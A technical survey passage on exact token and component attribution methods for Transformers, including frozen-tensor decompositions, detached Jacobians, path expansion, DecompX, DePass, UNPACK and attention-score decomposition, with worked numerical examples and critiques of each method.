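$\mathcal{T}_X$, when folded back into four indices, contains a $D \times D$ matrix $T_{ij}$ for every pair of positions. The final vector at position $i$, apart from the bias, is $y_i = \sum_j T_{ij}x_j$. Atad and colleagues propose three ways to reduce each $T_{ij}$ to one number: taking its norm, projecting it on the input and output vectors, and projecting it on the direction of a class or next token.

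We can compare them on the two-layer example that rollout got wrong, where the logit was 1.63. Multiplying out the two layers gives these matrices for the second position:

$$T_{21} = \mathrm{diag}(0.19,\ 7.56), \qquad T_{22} = \mathrm{diag}(1.02,\ 1.44)$$

The tokens are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, the output vector $y_2$ is $(0.19, 1.44)$, and the readout vector $e_c$ is $(1, 1)$. The norm in the table is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector.

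| Method | Score | First token | Second token | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\lVert T_{ij}\rVert$ | 7.56 | 1.44 | Nothing in particular |
| Input and output vectors | $y_i \cdot T_{ij}x_j$ | 0.04 | 2.07 | Squared length of the output vector, 2.11 |
| Class or token direction | $e_c \cdot T_{ij}x_j$ | 0.19 | 1.44 | The logit, 1.63 |

The norm gives the first token 84% of the total score, although that token supplied only 12% of the logit. The model would multiply any value in that token's second channel by 7.56, but the value there is zero. The norm doesn't depend on the token's vector, so it measures how strongly the model could respond to that position.

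Projecting onto the input and output vectors corrects this. Tokens that push the output vector toward its final direction get a positive score, and tokens that push against it get a negative one. However, the total may carry little information about the prediction. If the last step is a normalization with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the squared length of the output vector is always $D$. In BERT-base, which has 768 channels, the scores would add up to 768 whether the prediction was confident or uncertain.

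Only the third projection explains a particular prediction. Because the softmax depends on differences between logits, we can also project onto the difference between two readout vectors, $e_c - e_d$, to see which tokens favoured class $c$ over class $d$.

In models with biases, the second and third totals fall short by $y_i \cdot b_i$ and $e_c \cdot b_i$, where $b_i$ is the part of $b_X$ at position $i$. Atad and colleagues left biases out when they scored tokens for their masking tests.

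### Computing the tensor

Atad and colleagues compute $\mathcal{T}_X$ without building and multiplying these matrices. They run the model once, store the attention weights, gates and standard deviations, and run it again with these values held constant. Standard software can then compute the frozen model's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. The Jacobian of a linear function is the function's own matrix, so this Jacobian is exactly $\mathcal{T}_X$.

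The full tensor is still very large. Atad and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens, so for BERT-base $L = 128$ and $D = 768$, which makes $LD = 98{,}304$. The number of entries is

$$(LD)^2 = 98{,}304^2 \approx 9.66 \text{ billion}$$

At four bytes each, this comes to 38.7 gigabytes for one short text. But an explanation usually concerns a single output position, such as the last token of a prompt or the marker from which BERT reads off a class. The slice for one position has

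$$D \times L \times D = 768 \times 128 \times 768 \approx 75.5 \text{ million}$$

entries, or 302 megabytes, which is smaller by a factor of $L$. Anyone who needs the full tensor can save graphics memory by feeding the frozen model one basis input at a time (a 1 in a single channel of a single token, and zeros elsewhere). Each pass produces one column, so this text would take 98,304 passes, though the software can group them into batches.

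Of the three scores, only the norm requires every entry of $T_{ij}$, and the other two can be computed without the slice. For a class direction, one backward pass from the number $e_c \cdot y_i$ in the frozen model gives all $LD$ derivatives, which take up 0.4 megabytes. Multiplying them by the token vectors gives the scores. The same method works for the input and output vectors if $y_i$ stays fixed as the direction of projection.

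Atad and colleagues report that memory limited their experiments to models of up to a billion parameters and moderate input lengths. Their published code supports image Transformers and several families of language models, including BERT, Pythia and Llama.

### The same idea in larger language models

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) independently develops nearly the same construction for models that write text. It applies the construction to models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The largest model it covers is a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

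Golden leaves the model's calculations as they are and changes only how the software differentiates them. A "detach" operation tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. He detaches the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each activation. The output stays the same, but the derivatives are now those of the frozen model. He calls the result the detached Jacobian, $J^+$. It contains one square matrix per input token, and the model's final vector is

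$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

There is no bias term because the method applies to models whose linear layers have no biases.

Golden tested the equation with prompts such as "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error (the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the model's output vector) was around $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit. In the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), he used 64-bit arithmetic, and the relative error fell below $10^{-13}$. The error shrinks as the precision rises, so it is probably just rounding.

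Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian $J$, with nothing detached, by the input gave a result far from the output. A single activation function shows why. Llama and Qwen use Swish, which multiplies $z$ by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z = 1$, the gate and the output are both 0.73, so multiplying the frozen gate by the input gives the correct output, while the ordinary derivative gives 0.93. Normalization is a more extreme case. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the ordinary derivative in that direction is zero, and multiplying the Jacobian by the vector gives zero whatever the output is. To match the output, an ordinary Jacobian needs an added constant, $F(X) - JX$, which can't be attributed to any token.

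Rounding-level accuracy confirms the algebra, but it can't show that Golden froze the right factors. The feed-forward layers in Llama multiply two numbers for each neuron, one of which has passed through Swish. Golden freezes that one and lets the other vary. Suppose the Swish factor is 2 and comes from one token, and the other factor is 3 and comes from a second token. Golden's choice assigns the whole product of 6 to the second token. Freezing the 3 and writing Swish as a gate would assign it to the first token and also reproduce the output exactly.

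Golden then applied the singular value decomposition to the matrices $J_i^+$. He summarized how many directions matter with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is 1 if only one direction matters. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in a Qwen 3 model and 1.06 in a Llama 3 model.

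Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, and Golden looked up the vocabulary words closest to them. For the prompt about the bridge, the output directions in Llama 3.2 3B matched plausible next words such as "most" (the model's prediction) and "first". The input directions matched words of the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection. Intermediate layers gave recognizable words only from a certain depth, roughly layer 25 in Qwen 3 14B. In 38 of the 100 phrases, the Qwen model's secondary directions matched related words from other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for vase and window.

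Golden concludes from the low rank that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation, but this also depends on how the token's vector lines up with them. In the two-layer example, $T_{21} = \mathrm{diag}(0.19, 7.56)$ has a stable rank of only 1.0006. The first token has nothing in the second channel, so its whole contribution of 0.19 comes through the smaller singular value. Keeping only the larger one would reduce that contribution to zero.

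He also tried steering a model with the matrices. He computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer. After "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic representations, but he calls the results a pilot, with one example for each of three models. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 maps most inputs to almost the same direction, so it may work much like the fixed steering vectors that researchers already add to a model's layers.

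The method is computationally demanding for long prompts. It took about ten seconds to process eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 channels. The eight matrices have 75.5 million entries in total, exactly as many as the BERT slice for 128 tokens. Golden also wrote a version that finds only the leading singular vectors without building the matrices. It handled up to 100 tokens with 16 vectors each, and just over 400 tokens with one vector each, but the reconstruction was less precise.

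### Exact at one input, uncertain nearby

The tensor reproduces the output at $X$ by construction. Atad and colleagues also call it a local approximation of the Transformer, which suggests that it stays accurate when the input changes a little. They support this with a bound on the error. If $\epsilon$ is the change to the input, and the tensor's prediction includes its bias, then

$$\lVert \mathcal{T}_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)\rVert$$

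The proof uses the fact that the tensor is exact at $X$, so its error at $X + \epsilon$ is the difference between the change it predicts, $\mathcal{T}_X\epsilon$, and the actual change, $F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)$. By the triangle inequality, the length of this difference is at most the sum of the lengths of the two changes.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't support the claim. If we predict that the output stays at $F(X)$, the error is $\lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)\rVert$, which is the bound's second term. The bound for the tensor adds $\lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert\lVert\epsilon\rVert$ to this, so it can't show that the tensor predicts the output for nearby inputs any better than assuming no change. The same proof works for any matrix, as long as we add a constant that makes it match the output at $X$, and the zero matrix has the smallest bound.

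The tensor may do better or worse than the constant guess. When the input $z$ to Swish rises from 1 to 1.1, the true output rises from 0.731 to 0.825. The frozen gate predicts 0.804, which is much closer than the constant guess of 0.731. When the input to normalization is scaled from $(1, -1)$ to $(1.1, -1.1)$, the true output remains $(1, -1)$, so the constant guess is exactly right. The frozen version still divides by the old standard deviation of 1 and predicts $(1.1, -1.1)$, an error of 0.14, which is the largest that the bound allows.

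The ordinary Jacobian $J$ predicts the effect of small changes better than the frozen tensor $\mathcal{T}_X$ does. It predicts an output of $F(X) + J\epsilon$, which is 0.824 in the Swish example, and its error shrinks faster than $\epsilon$ wherever the model is smooth. Although $\mathcal{T}_X$ splits the output exactly, it usually differs from $J$, so its error generally shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

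The first term of the bound can also be enormous. Atad and colleagues limit $\lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert$ by multiplying together limits for all the layers, and each attention layer contributes the factor

$$\sqrt{L}\,\sum_h \lVert W_{V,h}W_{O,h}\rVert + 1$$

With 128 tokens and 12 heads whose value-output maps have norm 1, this is about 137. The product over twelve such layers is more than $10^{25}$, even if every other factor is 1. The real norm is surely far smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a model of ordinary depth.

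Golden writes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which he computed it, and that it changes drastically a short distance away. He called the model "locally linear" in the first version of the paper and "pointwise linear" in the revised version. He adds that this limitation matters less for language models, because their inputs are always vectors of actual tokens and never points in between.

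However, replacing one token with another moves the input much further than a small $\epsilon$, and researchers who measure causal effects make changes of that size. In the two-token head from the beginning, the frozen version predicts that removing the first token lowers the output from 11 to 7. Running the head again without that token gives 14, so predicting no change from 11 would be more accurate.

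## Tracing the contributions of heads, neurons and paths

Multiplying a model's layers into one tensor gives each token's contribution to the output, but it hides the heads and neurons through which that contribution passed. We can keep them visible by multiplying out the brackets in the product and leaving the terms separate. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion and apply it to small attention-only models.

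### Multiplying out two layers

With frozen attention matrices, an attention layer and its residual stream have the matrix $\mathcal{I}$ plus one Kronecker product per head. If $h$ runs over the heads of layer 1 and $g$ over the heads of layer 2, then

$$\Big(\mathcal{I} + \sum_g W_g^{\top} \otimes A_g\Big)\Big(\mathcal{I} + \sum_h W_h^{\top} \otimes A_h\Big) = \mathcal{I} + \sum_h W_h^{\top} \otimes A_h + \sum_g W_g^{\top} \otimes A_g + \sum_{g,h} (W_hW_g)^{\top} \otimes A_gA_h$$

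The identity term on the right-hand side is the direct path, which carries a token's vector along the residual stream to the readout without passing through any head. In a language model, this path can use only the current token, so it helps predict the word that tends to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The next two sums contain the paths through a single head.

The last sum contains the paths through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 2. Each pair acts like a single head with the attention matrix $A_gA_h$ and the value-output map $W_hW_g$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

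The earlier two-layer example had one head per layer and a logit of 1.63. Path expansion splits that logit as follows:

| Path | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 1 head only | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2 head only | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Both heads | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.19 | 1.44 |

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. At each layer, a path either skips the heads or goes through one of them, so a model with $N$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^N$ paths. Two layers of twelve heads give 169 paths. GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads, has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. If paths can also either go through or skip each feed-forward layer, the number rises to about $10^{17}$.

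Elhage and colleagues measure paths in groups, by the number of heads they pass through. They run the model once to record the attention matrices and reuse these in every later run. The second run computes each head's output but doesn't add it to the residual stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. The third run adds the outputs recorded in the second, which brings in the paths through one head, and the fourth brings in the paths through two. The change in the model's prediction error from one run to the next shows how much each group matters. In their two-layer model, the paths through two heads mattered little, though they speculate that these pairs, which they call virtual heads, are more important in larger models.

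### Splitting the logit by its last component

Direct logit attribution sorts the paths by the last component they pass through. In a pre-norm model, the final vector is the original token vector $x$ plus the outputs $o_m$ of all the components at that position. The logit is therefore

$$e_c \cdot x + \sum_m e_c \cdot o_m$$

if we hold the scale of the final normalization fixed and leave out biases. Each term is the direct contribution of one component. The calculation needs a single forward pass and one dot product per component, and it works equally well for heads, neurons and whole feed-forward layers.

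In the example, the direct contributions are 1.00 for the token vector, 0.29 for the layer 1 head and 0.34 for the layer 2 head. The path through both heads contributes 0.05, which counts only toward the layer 2 head even though it depends on the layer 1 head's output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) points out that this makes the method less informative about early layers, whose effects mostly pass through later ones.

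We could instead credit each head with every path that runs through it. Both heads would then get 0.34, but the total would be 1.68 because the shared path counts twice. Contributions that include indirect paths add up to the logit only if we take them all from a single depth, for example from all the heads in one layer plus the residual stream that bypasses them.

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023 as an extension of ALTI, uses direct logit attribution to score input tokens. It takes a language model's attention weights and hidden vectors from one forward pass and splits each attention layer's direct contribution to the logit by source position. The vector at a source position mixes information from several input tokens, so the method multiplies ALTI's maps of token scores across the earlier layers and uses the result to divide that position's contribution among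 the tokens. Researchers can also break down each token's score by layer. The method adds little computation because the maps contain only one number per pair of positions.

The method does not divide a feed-forward layer's direct contribution among tokens. It also loses some precision by using scores in place of vectors between layers. In the two-layer example, the layer 2 head takes 0.24 from position 2. In ALTI's map, 7% of that position comes from the first token, so the method assigns that token 0.017, whereas its exact share is 0.001. In total, the first token receives 0.21 of the logit instead of 0.19.

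### Keeping only the strong edges

Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, produces a graph instead of a list of scores. The nodes are the vectors at each position and depth, and the edges are the computations that connect them. After one forward pass, the method works backward from the final vector. It scores every edge into a node, discards the edges that score below a threshold, and repeats this for the nodes that the remaining edges come from.

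*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) explains that the method scores edges with the same closeness measure as ALTI. The measure doesn't involve the readout vector, so the graph is the same whichever next token we ask about. A feed-forward layer counts as one edge that starts and ends at the same position, and this edge isn't divided among the tokens that activated the layer.

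Pruning makes the method fast, but it can remove a contribution that is split across several edges. In the two-layer example, the edge from position 1 supplies 6% of the final vector at position 2, and the corresponding edge one layer earlier supplies 7%. A threshold of 10% removes both edges, so the first token disappears from the graph even though it contributes 12% of the logit.

### Carrying vectors forward

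*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the list of paths and the loss of precision by carrying a separate vector for each input token through the whole model. At each position $i$, the $L$ vectors $x_{i \leftarrow k}$, one for each input token $k$, add up to the model's own vector. At the input, $x_{i \leftarrow i}$ is the whole token vector and the others are zero.

An attention layer then updates them by

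$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j A_h[i,j]\;x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_h$$

The other steps use the same frozen standard deviations and gates that Atad and colleagues later used to build their tensor, so the result is exactly $T_{ik}x_k$, apart from the biases. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, the vectors contain 12.6 million numbers per layer, compared with 9.66 billion for the full tensor. The memory needed still grows with the square of the text's length, and Modarressi and colleagues say limited resources kept them from testing GPT-2.

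They also pass the vectors through the small network that turns BERT's final vector into class scores. This gives each token one signed score per class.

Modarressi and colleagues also divide the biases among the tokens, so that these scores add up to the full prediction. Token $k$ receives a share of each bias $b$ proportional to $|b \cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|$. They reason that a bias should go mainly to vectors that are long and closely aligned with it. But because of the absolute value, a vector that points against the bias also receives a positive share. If the bias is $(1, 1)$ and two tokens supply $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, the dot products are 2 and −1, and the second token gets a third of the bias. They chose this rule after preliminary tests, and nothing in the model requires it.

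*DePass* (Hong, Jiang et al., 2025) extends the forward method from tokens to any parts that add up to the hidden vectors. The method starts with $M$ such parts at a chosen layer. These may be input tokens, the heads of that layer plus the residual stream, the neurons plus the residual stream, or two projections of the same vector. At the end, a dot product with the readout vector gives each part's share of a logit. A researcher can also stop earlier and take the dot product with another direction, such as one that separates true from false statements.

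Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a text's language from the hidden vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. They used its weights to split the vectors at layer 15 into a language part and a remainder, and carried both through the rest of the model. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Stieltjes, the remainder matched words such as "Dutch" and "Holland", whether the question was in English, French or German. The language part matched common words in the question's language, such as "nicht" and "eine" for German.

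DePass treats attention and normalization as DecompX does, but uses a different rule for neurons. The computation it requires grows in proportion to $M$. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 neurons, too many to process at once, so the calculation needs several batches.

### How to divide a neuron's output

A feed-forward neuron computes one output from the sum of its inputs, and that output can be divided among the inputs in many ways. A method therefore has to choose a rule for dividing it or leave it whole.

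Suppose a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one component contributes +3 to its input and another contributes −1, the input and output are both 2. The frozen gate is then $2/2 = 1$, and the proportional rule of DecompX attributes 3 of the output to the first component and −1 to the second.

DePass instead applies softmax to the amounts that the components supply. If component $m$ supplies $a_m$, its fraction of the output is

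$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

For +3 and −1, the softmax fractions are 98.2% and 1.8%, which gives credits of 1.96 and 0.04. The credits add up to 2 under both rules, but the second component, which inhibited the neuron, gets negative credit under the proportional rule and a small positive credit under softmax.

Causal effects don't show which split is correct. Removing the second component raises the neuron's output from 2 to 3, so that component's effect is −1, as in the proportional split. Removing the first component instead lowers the output to 0, so its effect is 2, which is much closer to the softmax split.

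Softmax has a further consequence for components that supply nothing. Since $e^0 = 1$, a zero component still gets a positive share:

| Rule | Supplies +3 | Supplies −1 | Supplies 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 1.87 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The component that supplied 0 receives more than twice as much of the neuron's output as the one that supplied −1. If there were a hundred such zero components instead of one, they would together receive 83% of the output.

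Such components are common when DePass scores input tokens. A language model's first position can't receive anything from later tokens, so the vectors for those tokens are zero there. The published formula makes no exception for zero vectors. Unless the software does, every later token gets some credit in the first feed-forward layer at a position it can't have influenced, and attention then passes that credit on.

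The way we divide the input also changes the result. In the proportional rule, merging two components adds their shares. Softmax behaves differently, as an example in the DePass appendix shows. The model splits "Catalonia" into the tokens "Catal" and "onia", which score 6.16 and 1.27. When Hong and colleagues treat the word as one component from the start, it scores 6.38 instead of the sum, 7.43, and the other words' scores rise to make up the difference. They regard token scores and word scores as equally effective.

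Suppose a component's share depends only on the amount it supplies and the neuron's total input $z$, and varies continuously with that amount. Suppose also that the shares always add up to $\phi(z)$, however we divide the input. Then merging two components that supply $a$ and $b$ into one that supplies $a+b$ must leave their combined share unchanged. The only rule that satisfies these conditions makes each share proportional to the amount supplied, so a component that supplies $a$ gets $a\,\phi(z)/z$. Softmax doesn't meet the first condition because each of its shares also depends on how the rest of the input is divided.

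Hong and colleagues acknowledge that softmax began as a heuristic and defend it with empirical results. Their appendix compares it with dividing the activation linearly and with a rule that subtracts the smallest amount before dividing by the total. In a masking test on factual prompts, hiding the top tenth of tokens lowered the answer's probability by 80.8% with softmax, 59.4% with linear division and 64.8% with the third rule. The advantage is substantial, but it comes from one set of prompts and one model, Llama 2 7B. Because the test depends only on the order of the tokens, it doesn't justify the size of their scores or giving positive credit to a component that supplied nothing.

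### Working backward from the target

Forward methods must carry every component they score through the network. Layer-wise Target Propagation instead carries the readout vector backward, so it needs only one vector per position. Jantsch and colleagues call this propagated vector the effective target. At any depth, its dot product with a component's output is that component's score, which includes contributions through indirect paths.

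We can follow the steps in the two-layer example if we send the target back only through the value-output maps. The readout vector at position 2 is $(1, 1)$. On the way back through layer 2, the residual stream copies this vector unchanged, and the head adds a second copy transformed by $W$ and the attention weights. The effective target is then $(0.09, 1.8)$ at position 1 and $(1.01, 1.2)$ at position 2. The layer 1 head wrote $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0.09, 0.2)$ at those positions. The dot products of these outputs with the effective targets add up to 0.34, which is the head's direct contribution of 0.29 plus the 0.05 that went through layer 2.

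After one forward and one backward pass, scoring each additional component takes only a dot product. On a set of long question-answering prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured 129 seconds for their method and 5,452 seconds for DePass. On short factual prompts, the times were 5.0 and 14.9 seconds. The two methods had similar memory requirements because the backward pass needs the activations stored during the forward pass.

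If the target travels only through the value-output maps and the ungated factor of each neuron, the method computes the gradient of the frozen model, which Golden obtained by detaching. Jantsch and colleagues also send it through the factors that control the flow. In the earlier Llama neuron, where one token supplied the Swish factor of 2 and another the factor of 3, Golden's choice gave the whole product of 6 to the second token. Layer-wise Target Propagation follows both routes with a weight of one half each, so each token gets 3. (The formula for the Swish route in the main text omits the other factor, here 3, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

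For attention heads, half the weight goes to the values, a quarter to the queries and a quarter to the keys. The paths through the queries and keys cross the softmax, where the researchers use an approximation that breaks completeness. The normalized residual would be 0 if the scores added up to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the method's residual at the input was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input.

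On factual prompts, token scores performed best in masking tests when 50% to 70% of the weight went to the values and the ungated factors, while scores for heads and neurons performed best at about 20%. This difference suggests that the model's computation alone doesn't determine the division. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50% for both.

### Passing credit through three branches

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, also works backward, but it passes numbers instead of the vectors used in Layer-wise Target Propagation. It starts with the direct contributions to a target token. These are measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. UNPACK then divides each component's credit in two steps.

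The method first divides a head's credit among source positions, and a feed-forward layer's credit among neurons, in proportion to how much each position or neuron added along a chosen direction. That direction is the readout vector at the final position, and the layer's own output for components reached further back. The method then passes the credit of each source position or neuron to the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream there. The process ends at the input tokens.

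The output includes a signed score for every token, scores for how strongly one component influences another, and a list of named paths. A path might, for example, start at the second occurrence of a name, go through a feed-forward layer and enter a particular head through its values. One forward pass supplies all the data, but preparing the scores takes time proportional to the square of the number of layers. The number of paths still grows very quickly with depth, so Chen and colleagues discard credits below 0.001 when listing paths, but not when computing the token scores.

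Proportional shares become unstable when positive and negative amounts nearly cancel, because the total in the denominator approaches zero. UNPACK therefore replaces the total of the amounts $r_i$ with

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta\sum_i |r_i|\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

For a neuron that receives +3 and −1, the total is 2, but the floor is $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. If the neuron has a credit of 2, the components get 1.88 and −0.63, which add up to 1.25 and leave 0.75 unassigned. Chen and colleagues describe the floor as a safeguard against near-cancellation, but at $\beta = 0.8$ it takes effect as soon as the opposing amounts exceed a tenth of the sum of absolute values.

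They tested eight values of the floor $\beta$ on 15 short prompts. Without a floor, the token ranking did no better than chance in a masking test. For every value from 0.2 to 2.0, it beat the reverse ranking on all 15 prompts, with no clear trend in the margin. So some floor is necessary, but the test barely distinguishes between values in this range. The ranking passes even at 2.0, where every division assigns at most half of the credit it receives.

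A separate experiment supports dividing credit by what each position added to the output, instead of by attention weight alone. On prompts that ask for one of two names, the attention-weight version ranked the start-of-text marker as the top token in 32% of cases, while UNPACK's rule never did. Heads give this marker large weights, but it adds little to their output, as with BERT's separator.

UNPACK divides a head's credit among source positions, then sends a third each through the keys, queries and values. This split matters because the three branches can lead to different components and even different positions. Chen and colleagues claim that the results are stable when the floor changes, but they report no tests with other weights. In Layer-wise Target Propagation, the corresponding weights made a clear difference.

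The value branch also doesn't account for which part of a head's value vector the target uses. It divides credit by how much each earlier component contributed to the whole vector. Suppose two components supply $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to a value vector, and $W_O$ passes on only the second channel. UNPACK's scores are 9 and 1, so the first component gets 90% of the credit even though nothing it supplied leaves the head. $W_O$ can change the components' shares in this way because a matrix can keep one direction and remove another. Chen and colleagues justify ignoring $W_O$ by arguing that it scales every share alike, which would be true if it were a single number.

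## Explaining why attention falls where it does

An exact contribution that holds the attention weights fixed can miss a token's whole effect. Suppose a head's scores for two tokens are $\ln 4$ and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the values are single numbers, 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the output is

$$0.8 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.2$$

The first token has weight 0.8 and contributes 0, while the second has weight 0.2 and contributes 0.2. If we remove the first token, the second gets all the weight and the output rises to 1. The first token's only effect in this head is to draw attention away from the second, and a decomposition with frozen weights gives it no credit for that. UNPACK and Layer-wise Target Propagation send some credit through the queries and keys, but in proportions that their designers chose. To explain why the weights are 0.8 and 0.2,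 we have to decompose the scores that produce them.

### The score as a sum over pairs of components

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the score that position $q$ gives to position $k$ is

$$s_{qk} = x_q\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_k^{\top}$$

This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in $x_q$ if we fix $x_k$, and linear in $x_k$ if we fix $x_q$. The matrix in the middle, $\Omega = W_QW_K^{\top}$, is the head's query-key matrix. Each of the two vectors comes from the residual stream, so it is a sum of the outputs $o_m$ of earlier components. Multiplying out the two sums gives

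$$s_{qk} = \sum_m\sum_n o_m^{(q)}\;\Omega\;o_n^{(k)\top}$$

Each term in the sum for an attention score belongs to a pair of components, one that wrote to the query position and one that wrote to the key position. The sum is exact if we hold the normalization scales fixed. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 components before it (the token vector, 132 heads and 11 feed-forward layers), so a single score has 20,736 terms.

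Query and key biases fit into the same form. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) appends a 1 to every vector and adds a row and column to $\Omega$ to hold the bias terms. Many newer models, including Llama, also rotate each query and key by an angle set by its position, so that the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

Softmax adds a complication, because only the differences between scores in the same row matter. If we add 5 to both scores in the example, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. A pair of components that raises every score in a row by the same amount therefore has no effect, however large its terms are. What we need to explain is the ratio of two weights:

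$$\frac{A_{qj}}{A_{qk}} = e^{\,s_{qj}-s_{qk}}$$

A term that adds $c$ to the difference multiplies this ratio by $e^c$. If one pair of components supplied $\ln 3$ of the $\ln 4$ difference, removing that term would lower the ratio from 4 to 4/3. The weights would become 0.57 and 0.43, and the head's output would rise from 0.2 to 0.43.

With more than two tokens, an explanation must account for several differences at once. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a particular token. In the paper's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they replace softmax with *relative attention*, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention is linear, so it still splits into a sum over components. It is positive whenever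 a token gets more than an equal share of the attention.

However, a token can have high relative attention and still receive little weight. With scores of 1, 3 and −5, the first token has a relative attention of $1 - (-1) = 2$, but its weight is only 12%. Its relative attention is high because the third token's score is very low, even though the third token has almost no effect on the first token's weight.

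### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A list of 20,736 terms explains little unless most of them are negligible. Franco and Crovella found that they mostly aren't: nearly every earlier head writes something that affects the query or the key. They therefore looked for directions in which only a few terms matter, and took them from the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_q\cdot u_r)(x_k\cdot v_r)$$

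In GPT-2 small, this sum has at most 64 terms, because queries and keys have 64 channels. A term is large if the query position has a large component along $u_r$ and the key position has a large component along $v_r$.

They tested the idea in 2024 on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that occurs only once. For each score, they treated as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and kept the rest. Across 256 prompts, they typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. One head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on a single direction. A head that detects repeated words used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens.

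The noise rule can discard terms that affect the score. If the terms are 5, 4 and −4, it discards 4 and −4 because they cancel, and attributes the score of 5 to the first term alone. But removing only the 4 would lower the score to 1.

To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote along the directions they had kept. They selected the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total, then repeated the process from those heads. Other researchers had already identified a circuit for this task through interventions. About half of the heads on the most frequent traced edges belonged to that circuit (precision 0.52), and they included about two thirds of its heads (recall 0.69).

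The interventions provide better evidence. Removing the signal on an edge made the model worse at the task in almost every case tested, and amplifying the signal made it better. These changes were tiny, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors was generally above 0.999.

The latest version of the method, ACC++, uses the actual softmax in place of relative attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, treat each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate cause. They estimate with integrated gradients how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, and remove the strongest ones in turn until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges of a graph. This makes the graphs much smaller than those of the 2025 method, ACC:

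| Model | Edges per prompt, ACC | Edges per prompt, ACC++ | ACC++ signals that pass the description test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

These figures are for the task with two names. In the description test, one language model describes a signal in a few words, and a judge model decides which texts fit the description. A signal passes if the judge accepts texts that activate it significantly more often than it accepts random texts. Most signals in the largest model fail even this lenient test.

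The graphs also show that a head can do the same job in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, one head copies the right name to the output whichever name comes first. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't help when the right name comes first, and the head then relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Pythia's graphs varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

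Franco and colleagues note that ACC++ doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write its signal, so some branches of the graph end there. The removal procedure finds only one set of signals whose loss would end the attention, but there may be others.

All these methods assume that singular vectors correspond to features, the concepts that the model represents as directions. Linear algebra doesn't guarantee this. If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, for instance, any set of perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors.

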